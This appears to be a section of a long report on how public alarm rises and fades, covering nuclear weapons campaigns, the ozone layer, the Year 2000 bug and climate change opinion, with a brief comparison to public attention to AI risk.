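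The arms race did not slow down as public alarm faded. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The earlier period included most of the temporary halt in testing, which exaggerates the contrast, but testing certainly continued after 1963. Both superpowers also built more accurate missiles, and American ones could now carry several warheads aimed at separate targets.

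Boyer offers five reasons for the quiet. Treaties gave an impression of progress. Tests moved underground, where television crews could not film them. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, which improved the atom's public image. Experts turned nuclear strategy into a specialised subject and reassured the public that the weapons existed to prevent their own use. Finally, activists turned their attention to the Vietnam War.

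The treaty and the end of visible tests explain the start of the decline better than Vietnam or official publicity. Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, was already writing about the changed mood in January 1964, more than a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in Vietnam, and officials did most to publicise nuclear power and deterrence later in the decade. Vietnam helps to explain why attention did not recover. By July 1966, SANE's board had placed disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

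The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave a different explanation. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, who told him that they had stopped feeling in order to carry on, and he called this "psychic numbing". Lifton argued that Americans were doing something similar. In his view, people normally accept their own death partly because they expect their children or their work to outlive them, and nuclear war threatened those too. Americans could not face such a loss, so they suppressed what they knew about it and continued with their daily lives.

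Boyer found the idea suggestive but objected that it could not explain why people were alarmed in 1960 and quiet in 1970, because the bomb threatened everything in both years. Something else must have changed how willing people were to think about it, and Boyer's five reasons are possible explanations.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs proposed a more general account of rising and falling attention. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was writing about pollution, but he thought that most important domestic problems in the United States went through the same five stages, which together he called the issue-attention cycle:

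1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event, or some other cause, brings alarmed discovery. People also become enthusiastic because they believe that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
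4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others grow bored. By then a newer issue is usually attracting attention.
5. In the post-problem stage, interest revives only now and then. The institutions that people created during the alarm usually survive, and the problem receives more attention on average than it did before the cycle began.

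The years up to 1963 only roughly fit the beginning of Downs's account. In 1946 experts were alarmed and the public was not, as in the first stage, but nearly everyone had already heard of the bomb. The 1954 tests were then a dramatic event. Downs says that enthusiasm accompanies the discovery of a problem, but here it peaked nine years after the tests, when governments signed a treaty.

Downs's third stage, when the public realizes what solving the problem would cost, is harder to find. Few Americans seem to have lost interest because they calculated the cost of disarmament. Many thought governments had begun to solve the problem, so they never had to consider the cost. Downs's account leaves little room for a partial remedy to end public attention before people see the remedy's limits.

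His last stage fits better, since the treaty stayed in force, SANE survived in a weaker form, and interest revived briefly in 1969 when the Senate debated a missile defence system. But 2% of Americans mentioned nuclear war that year, which doesn't suggest that attention had settled at a higher level than in 1945.

Downs also named three features of problems likely to go through the cycle: only a minority suffers from them, a majority or a powerful group benefits from their causes, and they aren't exciting, or have stopped being so. Nuclear war would harm almost everyone, but most people can ignore it from day to day because it harms hardly anyone until it happens. Military contractors and the regions that depend on them benefited from the weapons. Once the tests went underground, there was also little to see. On these criteria one would expect attention to fade, although Downs was not quite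 describing dangers that lie entirely in the future.

### The Freeze campaign

Attention returned after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 promising a military build-up. Randall Forsberg, a defence policy researcher, had drafted a short appeal in 1980 for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal grew into the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. Voters could understand a freeze without knowing anything about warheads, and activists could put it on a local ballot.

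In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that put them on the ballot. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, cites a survey in which 77% of Americans supported a freeze if both sides observed it, with little difference between men and women or between income groups. They did not support a freeze that only the United States would observe.

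The campaign resembles Downs's second stage more closely than the test ban movement does, because alarm and confidence in a simple solution arrived together. It also declined sooner. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982, so it was already falling when the most famous warning of the decade was shown on television.

### *The Day After*

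On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The script left it unclear which side started the war. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help the production only if the film-makers blamed the Soviet Union, and they refused.

*Before and After The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the film's audience at over 80 million. *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (Physicians for Social Responsibility, 2018) puts it at more than 100 million, nearly two-thirds of the people watching television at the time. By either estimate, at least a third of Americans saw the same warning on one evening. Because ABC had announced the date in advance, researchers could question people before and after the broadcast, which they can seldom do with an event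 that alarms the public.

Fiske reviewed the dozens of studies that followed. She found that people thought more about nuclear war after the broadcast, but this effect faded within several weeks. Viewers also became more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some were more worried, and in one study the emotional effects lasted at least two weeks.

People's views on policy did not measurably change. Fiske lists more than a dozen studies, some with national samples and others with students, that found no effect on support for arms control or on similar questions. They include an early version of work by Crossen and colleagues, who ran nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. Same-evening surveys would miss any change of mind that took a week of conversation, but other researchers returned days or months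 later and also found no shift in policy views.

The film could do little to increase support for a freeze, since most Americans already favoured one. It also proposed no policy. It showed what a nuclear war would do to Kansas, and viewers who supported the military build-up could conclude that the country needed stronger weapons to deter an attack.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reported larger effects, which they described as substantial. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, which can reveal changes too small to show up between two separate samples. After the broadcast, respondents felt more passive about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one, although Fiske's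 review had concluded that the film did not affect this confidence.

Even so, the respondents said they were more likely than before to take part in antinuclear activities. This is puzzling, because people who feel less able to prevent a war would normally be less inclined to try. Intentions stated soon after an upsetting film may have been a poor guide to what people did. Fiske reports no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or the newspapers. Some viewers called a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, but mostly to ask for information.

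Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak measured also appeared in people who had not watched the film. The researchers attribute this to the controversy around it, which had filled newspapers and news programmes. Other events that month could equally explain these changes, since almost everyone in the country had been exposed to the publicity, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The study may also have understated the effect of the publicity, which had begun before the first interviews.

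The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* argues that the film had an enormous impact on the national conversation about nuclear weapons. The studies support a weaker claim, that people talked and thought more about nuclear war, but only for weeks, and did not change their opinions.

Some activists came to doubt their own methods. *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised "bombing run" talks, in which a speaker describes what a bomb would do to the listeners' own city. It argued that these talks had numbed many people, and recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, as well as giving listeners something to do. The drop in confidence that Schofield and Pavelchak found gives this advice some support, though they studied a film rather than a talk that ended by asking for volunteers.

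### How seldom people thought about nuclear war

Even during the Freeze, far more people said they feared nuclear war than named it as the country's main problem. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), by Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick, concluded that people answering such an open question do not merely name the first thing that comes to mind, such as a story from that morning's news. If that is right, most of those who left out nuclear war did so because they thought other problems mattered more at the time, not just because they had forgotten it.

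Students became more likely to mention nuclear war unprompted. In a mid-1960s study, when public alarm was low, about 8% of American college students brought it up when asked about their concerns. When Mayton and Delamater repeated the exercise in 1986, about 18% did, still a minority.

Fiske drew on more than fifty studies, most of them surveys, to describe what the typical American believed, felt and did about nuclear war. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a sample in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Together, these answers imply that people thought they had very roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most had never signed a petition, written to a politician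 or given money to a group working on the issue.

A year later, Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* returned to this gap between belief and behaviour and compared ordinary citizens with antinuclear activists and survivalists. The activists thought about nuclear war often, for perhaps several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could prevent it. The survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that no one could prevent it but that they could live through it. Most people thought they could neither prevent a nuclear war nor survive one.

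Activists' opinions on nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than those of other Americans. The two groups differed more in how often they thought about the subject and how much they believed they could achieve. Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether these differences came before or after people became activists. Joining a movement may itself make people think about a danger more and feel more able to reduce it.

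The same evidence is relevant to Lifton's theory of psychic numbing, which implies that calm respondents are hiding dread, perhaps even from themselves. Psychiatrists reported patients with vivid fears of nuclear war, but people who seek out a therapist known for peace activism are not typical. Fiske thought that settling the question would take long interviews with a representative sample, and that no one had yet conducted them.

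Fiske also pointed out that ordinary people could be calm without numbing. Someone who believes her efforts would make no difference has little reason to spend time thinking about nuclear war, however terrible it would be. The apple picker and other respondents gave much the same reason in 1946. Fiske warned that researchers who worry about a danger may too easily assume that everyone else shares their urgency and is suppressing it.

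### How much the movements changed policy

Brief public attention could still have mattered if governments acted while it lasted. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's account by comparing opinion polls with changes in the organisation of the American government. These changes peaked either when public concern about an issue was highest or in the period just after. Public pressure could explain this timing, but an event that alarms voters may also prompt officials to act without pressure from voters.

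The test ban of 1963 fits this pattern, and the historian Lawrence Wittner has argued in several books that protest did much to make governments restrain their nuclear programmes. American leaders knew that most of the public disliked testing, and Kennedy spoke of the danger to children's bones when he presented the treaty. But in 1959, 77% of Americans had wanted to extend the halt in testing, and the Soviet Union still resumed tests in 1961, followed by the United States. The missile crisis also gave both governments a strong reason to cooperate that was unrelated to fallout.

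The terms of the treaty are probably the best evidence of the movement's influence. It ended the kind of testing that spread most fallout, which parents had complained about and campaigners had found to be the nuclear danger that frightened people most. But the weapons laboratories could continue testing underground. Boyer quotes an arms-control specialist who called the treaty an ecological blessing and an arms-control disaster.

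The Freeze did not achieve its stated aim. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn, and the superpowers never adopted the proposal. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Most voters supported one too, but evidently few chose their president on that basis.

Reagan nevertheless became more conciliatory. In *The Day After*, an article on the film, Craig (2023) argues that the film and other events of autumn 1983 led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. The political scientist Beth Fischer made a related case in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), where she also stressed a NATO exercise in November 1983 that seems to have alarmed Soviet leaders. Reagan had watched the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". But in the same entry he resolved to maintain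 a deterrent as well as to prevent a nuclear war, so the film may only have strengthened views he already held.

Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) supports this second reading. Lettow argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and built up American forces partly to bring the Soviet Union to negotiate. In November 1981, before the largest American protests, Reagan offered to cancel a new set of missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The treaty that he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 was based on much the same exchange.

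Wittner and others reply that the 1981 offer was a response to protest, since huge crowds had marched against the missiles in European cities that autumn. They add that Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, listened to Western scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. Both sides can be partly right. Protest seems to have made arms control more attractive to Western leaders, but without Gorbachev there would have been few agreements to sign. He was willing to accept deep cuts at least as much because of the Soviet economy and his own convictions as because of American opinion.

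The largest reductions also came late. The 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles five years after Americans' fear of war peaked, and the superpowers did not agree to cut their long-range weapons until July 1991. By then the Freeze campaign had merged with SANE, and the mass protests had long since ended.

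## The ozone layer and the Year 2000 computer bug: alarms that led to action

The campaigns against nuclear weapons left most of the weapons in place. Warnings about the ozone layer and the Year 2000 computer bug had more effect. Governments banned the chemicals that destroyed ozone, and organisations repaired their computers before the deadline. The public heard a great deal about both dangers, but officials and companies also had their own reasons to act.

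### Spray cans and the first ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it and reacts with another, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

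Few scientists backed the warning in public at first, and the chemical industry disputed it. That November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC sprays. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the group cited a Harvard study predicting that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate.

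Americans could easily connect the danger with their own lives. The average household had 30 to 40 spray cans, according to National Geographic (2013). In an episode of the television comedy *All in the Family*, a young husband picked up his wife's hair spray and called it a killer. In June 1975 the company now called SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* says that one executive had wanted to wait for a longer study to settle the science.

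Aerosols released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). These emissions had fallen by about 41% before the federal ban began in October 1978.

Consumers probably caused some of this fall, but the figures can't show how much. They measure the gas rather than sales, so they also fell when a company changed its propellant and its customers kept buying sprays. Companies also knew a ban was likely. A National Academy of Sciences report had supported Molina and Rowland's theory in September 1976, and three federal agencies then announced that they would phase the gases out. Switching could also save money. The EPA estimated that a ban might cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years but save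 consumers $58 million to $240 million, according to a notice from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

### From the spray ban to the Montreal Protocol

*The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) points out that banning sprays in a few countries was not enough. Manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about a third lower than in the 1960s, a loss no one had predicted. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it, and industrial countries stopped making almost all CFCs in 1996.

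Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and a decade after alarm about spray cans had peaked. This sequence contradicts the conventional account of the success, which Pielke sets out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In that account, scientists became certain and told the public, the public demanded action, governments responded, and industry then invented substitutes. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) also casts doubt on the newspaper's claim that the prospect of cancer deaths led to the treaty.

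The earlier alarm probably helped more slowly. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power to regulate substances likely to damage the stratosphere, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued to make the agency use it. This fits Downs's view that institutions created during an alarm outlast it. American manufacturers had already lost most of the spray market, and they preferred a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors over another law that bound only them. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits consumer boycotts along with scientists, public policy and new technology. Boycotts seem to have mattered more to the 1978 ban than to the 1987 treaty.

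### What made the ozone warning easier to act on

People could picture the ozone layer as a shield with a hole in it. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) that the ozone hole produced some public understanding and concern, while climate change had not. But more people knew of the hole than understood it. Meira Cartea reported in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (2016) that eight in ten Spaniards thought the hole was the main physical cause of climate change. The hole also became news only in 1985, so it cannot explain why Americans turned against spray cans ten years earlier.

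Skin cancer probably mattered more at that stage. It was a familiar disease that anyone could imagine getting. Shoppers could also act on the warning at little cost by buying a roll-on deodorant, although one person's choice made no measurable difference to the ozone layer.

Substitutes for sprays, such as pumps and other gases, were already on sale in 1975. For many other uses, companies still had no proven alternative when governments signed the protocol. They developed replacements partly because the protocol guaranteed a market for them.

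Governments also had few companies to deal with. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Legal Planet contrasts such diversified firms with fossil fuel companies, many of which sell little besides fossil fuels. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) calls the case "remarkably particular" in its subtitle. We cannot tell from a single case which of its advantages were essential.

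### Warning people about the Year 2000 bug

For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. A program might then reject a valid credit card or miscalculate a pension. Engineers knew how to correct the dates, but first they had to find them in millions of lines of code.

The British government set up an agency called Action 2000 after research showed that small firms were largely unaware of the Year 2000 bug. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1998), the publicity campaign it was then running had cost £3.76 million by the end of September 1998. The Register (1999) reported that the head of Action 2000 had told people to stock up on long-life milk, tinned food and biscuits, and that the Cabinet Office had stepped in to stop panic buying. The Independent reported that ministers planned a second campaign to calm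 the public, even though two in five businesses had still done nothing about the bug. In April 1999 the agency's head of publicity nevertheless said of the public that "we have not frightened them enough". That autumn the government sent every household a booklet, which BFI's *Action 2000* describes as partly meant to reassure.

Officials put more direct pressure on organisations. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes how independent assessors rated essential services by colour and Action 2000 made clear it would publicly name any organisation that fell behind. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports holding 35 hearings and sending hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. The committee believed its letters helped move responsibility from technicians to senior managers, which it considered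 crucial.

Americans heard more about the bug during 1999 but worried about it less, according to polls by Gallup (1999). Gallup interviewed about a thousand adults for the last poll.

| Share of Americans who | December 1998 | August 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a great deal about the bug | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Expected it to cause major problems | 34% | 11% | 7% |
| Were at least somewhat concerned | 56% | 36% | 29% |
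| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 36% | 42% |

The most likely reason is that people thought someone was dealing with the problem. In August, Gallup found widespread confidence in how government and large companies were preparing. More people planned to stockpile food even as fewer expected to need it, perhaps because a few extra tins cost little.

Repairs continued while public worry fell, so they did not depend on public fear. Publicity may still have put pressure on managers. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, suggested that serious disruption could have followed if media hype had not spurred progress in the second half of 1999. But in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), the economist John Quiggin offered another explanation, that managers who paid for repairs could claim success if nothing happened, while those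 who waited risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke.

### Averted disaster or false alarm

The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the bug, and one journalist put the worldwide total at $500 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* lists some failed credit card transactions in Britain, 150 slot machines that stopped working in Delaware, and telephone bills in Italy dated 1900. The most serious problem it lists was in Britain, where more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect Down's syndrome test results.

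The Senate committee judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary, but Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. He points out that Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and that many small firms made no preparations. None of them suffered serious failures. Consultants had expected about a third of all failures to come during 1999, as computers began to handle later dates, yet there were no reports of critical systems failing that year. He thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

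Defenders reply that latecomers did more than they seemed to. The committee thought countries had made many repairs in the last two months, using tools and lessons from those that started early, and that multinational companies had fixed their own systems abroad. Small firms may also have been using commercial software that its makers had already corrected. Quiggin answers that if latecomers could catch up so cheaply, Australia should have copied them. That is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited for another to develop the tools.

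The most frightening predictions concerned chips built into lifts, aircraft and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. Testing at the end of 1999 showed a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Ordinary software gave more cause for concern. Britain's Ministry of Defence found over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its work. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, told the BBC that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", but that most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair. His account fits the evidence better than the claim that a catastrophe was averted or the claim that the bug was a hoax. Large organisations with old, interconnected systems had good reason to repair them in advance, while many smaller ones could have waited. But Quiggin,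 writing in *Y2K* 25 years after the event, was still complaining that no one had seriously evaluated the costs and benefits.

### The preparedness paradox

Preventing a disaster also removes the best evidence that it was coming, so a successful warning can look like a false alarm. This is known as the preparedness paradox. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), describes a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as predictions of a disaster that never happened, but overlooked the Montreal Protocol.

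Opinion about the Year 2000 bug seems to have followed this pattern. Three days before the deadline, 59% of Americans called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an overreaction, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. In a January 2024 YouGov poll of Americans aged 30 and over, 68% called the bug an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, and 14% called it a serious problem that had been effectively managed. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them does not show exactly how far opinion moved.

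The paradox also gives people who raise false alarms an excuse. Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineer at University College London, compared defenders of the Year 2000 work to a man who sells tiger repellent in a London suburb and takes credit for the absence of tigers. Testing such claims requires evidence of what would have happened without action. For ozone, scientists can measure chlorine in the stratosphere and calculate its effects. NASA researchers estimated in 2009 that unchecked CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. For the bug, the best evidence comes from countries that prepared little, and it mostly supports the sceptics.

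If voters give no credit for prevention, politicians have less reason to pay for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although the study estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Yet *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 adults, found strong support for prevention, even if it meant higher taxes. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% favored prevention and 20% favored relief. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but seldom learn what officials spent on prevention.

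### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The table adds two conditions from the Year 2000 bug, a fixed deadline and a remedy that protects whoever pays for it.

| Condition | Ozone | Year 2000 bug | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple picture of the danger | Yes | Yes | Partly; films supply one, but experts dispute it |
| A danger people can imagine for themselves | Yes, skin cancer | Weakly | Yes for lost jobs, less so for loss of human control |
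| Something useful an individual can do | Yes, for sprays | Little | Little |
| An available remedy | For sprays at once, for other uses later | Yes, at a high price | Not for loss of human control |
| Few producers, with other business | Yes | Did not apply | Few leading producers, but some sell little besides AI |
| A fixed deadline | No | Yes | No |
| A remedy that protects whoever pays for it | Only with a treaty | Yes | Often not |

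The most encouraging similarity is the small number of producers. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so governments could regulate them directly, as they did the makers of CFCs. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell a replacement, whereas a company that sells only AI has no comparable substitute to sell. Its customers may also resist limits more than people resisted a new propellant in hair spray.

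Competition also makes AI's risks harder to reduce. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself whatever other banks did, but an AI developer that slows down to work on safety may lose ground to its rivals while the danger from their systems remains. CFC makers faced a milder form of this problem, which the treaty eased by binding their competitors too.

AI also has no deadline like 1 January 2000. Experts disagree about when, or whether, people might lose control of it, so a minister who waits another year is unlikely to be blamed. A warning that names a date could create some urgency, but campaigners would lose credibility if the date passed without incident.

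Everyday harms from AI meet more of the conditions than existential risk does. Parents can picture a chatbot harming their child, they can keep the child away from it, and a company can change the product without giving up AI. But action on these harms may leave existential risk mostly unaddressed, just as the American ban on CFCs in spray cans left them in refrigerators.

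## Climate change, 1988 to 2026: wide concern, low priority

The alarm over spray cans led to a ban within four years, and the Year 2000 bug stopped mattering soon after its deadline passed. The danger from climate change grows slowly and has no deadline, and scientists have been warning the public about it for almost four decades. Most people now believe the warning, but few rank climate change among their country's main problems.

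### Concern and salience since 1988

In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Newspapers put the story on their front pages. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised that summer to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. The table gives the share who worried "a great deal". The first three figures come from The Journalist's Resource and the others from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*.

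| Year | Worried "a great deal" |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% |
| 2007 | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% |
| 2011 | 25% |
| 2017 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% |

Another 22% worried "a fair amount" in March 2026, so about two-thirds of Americans were concerned. But hardly any Americans named the subject unprompted. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the environment, pollution and climate change together made up 1% of answers each month from April to September 2026. Priorities in other countries look similar. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that people in 107 countries most often named the economy, work, governance and safety.

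Global warming does not stand out even among environmental worries. In the same poll, 50% worried a great deal about polluted lakes and rivers, and 46% about the environmental impact of AI data centers (UPI, 2026). Few people had heard of the data center problem five years earlier, yet it worried Americans about as much as global warming did.

Ignorance cannot explain much of the gap between concern and salience. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that 68% of 1,068 Americans surveyed in April 2026 thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not. YouGov (2026) found that nearly half expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

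The sense that the danger is distant may explain more of this low priority. Gallup reports that 61% of Americans think the effects of warming have begun, but only 45% expect them to threaten their own way of life. The second figure was 25% in 1997, so the danger seems closer to people than it did then, but it has not moved up their list of national problems.

People have also become less hopeful. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults, 62% said that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points in four years. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the share among Democrats rose 18 points to 69%. Democrats have not started to deny the threat, although the extended parallel process model would predict this of frightened people who lose faith in the remedy. In the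 same survey, 87% of Democrats wanted the federal government to do more.

The priority people give to climate change can still rise briefly. In November 2021, when Britain hosted a United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, 40% of Britons named the environment among the most important issues facing the country, the highest share Ipsos's monthly index had recorded for the issue. The figure fell within months, as energy and food prices rose.

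### Politicians' cues and the economy

The American average combines opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming, according to Gallup. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure was 6%. The share of Democrats who blamed human pollution for the warming rose from 72% in 2001 to 90% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 52% to 28%.

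Political scientists explain such splits partly by elite cues, the signals that voters take from politicians they trust. Few people have time to judge climate science for themselves. Republicans had no partisan reason to doubt the danger when Bush promised action in 1988, but hearing Republican leaders call it exaggerated for twenty years has given them one.

Better-informed voters seem to rely on these cues more than other voters do. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party had become an increasingly important predictor of environmental concern. People seemed to divide by party only once they knew something about the issue and where each side stood. A campaign that makes a subject familiar may therefore also help to divide people over it. Americans may not yet have reached that stage with AI, since half of them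 told Pew in 2026 that they agreed with neither party on it.

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) is the best-known attempt to weigh politicians' influence on public concern against other causes. It combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a single quarterly measure of American concern and tested how well five factors accounted for its rises and falls: extreme weather, the supply of accurate scientific information, media coverage, elite cues, and campaigning by advocates and their opponents. It also controlled for the state of the economy.

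Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the most influence on public concern about climate change. Media coverage was important too, but it largely followed the same two factors. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and Brulle and colleagues found that giving the public scientific information had a minimal effect. Summarizing the work, Brulle and Jenkins concluded that education alone was unlikely to raise concern, and that communication had to serve a broader political strategy.

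Nine years give only 36 quarterly readings, which makes it hard to separate so many influences that changed at the same time. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans who were very worried fell from 41% to 28%. During the same period, the country went through a deep recession and Republican politicians united against a bill to limit emissions. Politicians may also speak about climate change more when they see that voters already care. The analysis supports the view that publicity about science does little by itself, but it is weaker evidence for how much each of the other causes matters.

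Some evidence also contradicts the finding about weather. According to Gallup, solid majorities of Americans reported an unusually warm winter in 2012, 2016 and 2017, and each time the share who worried a great deal about climate change was at least five percentage points higher than a year earlier. But Donald Trump was elected in 2016 and took office in 2017, which gave Democrats another reason to worry about climate policy. People's expectations may also affect how warm they think a winter was. Most of those who thought the winter of 2026 had been warm blamed climate change, while those who thought it had been cold were about evenly divided.

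When concern about climate change is split by party, policy can be unstable even if the national average is high. Pew has asked for a decade how much the federal government should do about warming, and the two parties have never been less than 51 points apart. According to Insurance Journal, Trump's second administration quickly reversed earlier policies to cut emissions. Only 31% of Republicans wanted more action, so he lost little support among his own voters.

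### What *An Inconvenient Truth* changed

Former vice-president Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* opened across the United States in June 2006. Most of it explains the evidence for climate change and its likely consequences. Specific advice, such as driving less and adjusting the thermostat, appears only during the closing credits.

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, measured what people did after the film opened, not just what they said. He used a list of the 1,389 postal areas where the film was shown and records of 12,902 carbon offsets sold by one American charity. People who buy offsets pay for projects, such as planting forests, that are meant to cancel out some of their own emissions. Jacobsen compared sales within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with sales farther away.

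In June and July 2006, offset purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. In other months, purchases in the two areas followed similar paths, so the film probably caused the difference. By October the effect was close to zero. The offsets usually covered one year, so buyers who were still committed would have bought again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. The charity did not remind its customers that a year had passed, so some may have forgotten.

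The 50% increase also came from a very low base. Jacobsen calculated that it amounted to 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. If every other seller had gained in proportion, the extra sales across the market would have offset the yearly emissions of roughly 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households.

Buying an offset may even have made some people feel they had done their part. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) describes a "single action bias", in which someone who worries about a risk takes one step to reduce it, feels better and stops. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they grew their crops, change how they sold them or lobby the government, but they seldom did more than one of these. Jacobsen couldn't tell whether film-goers behaved the same way, because he had records of only one kind of action.

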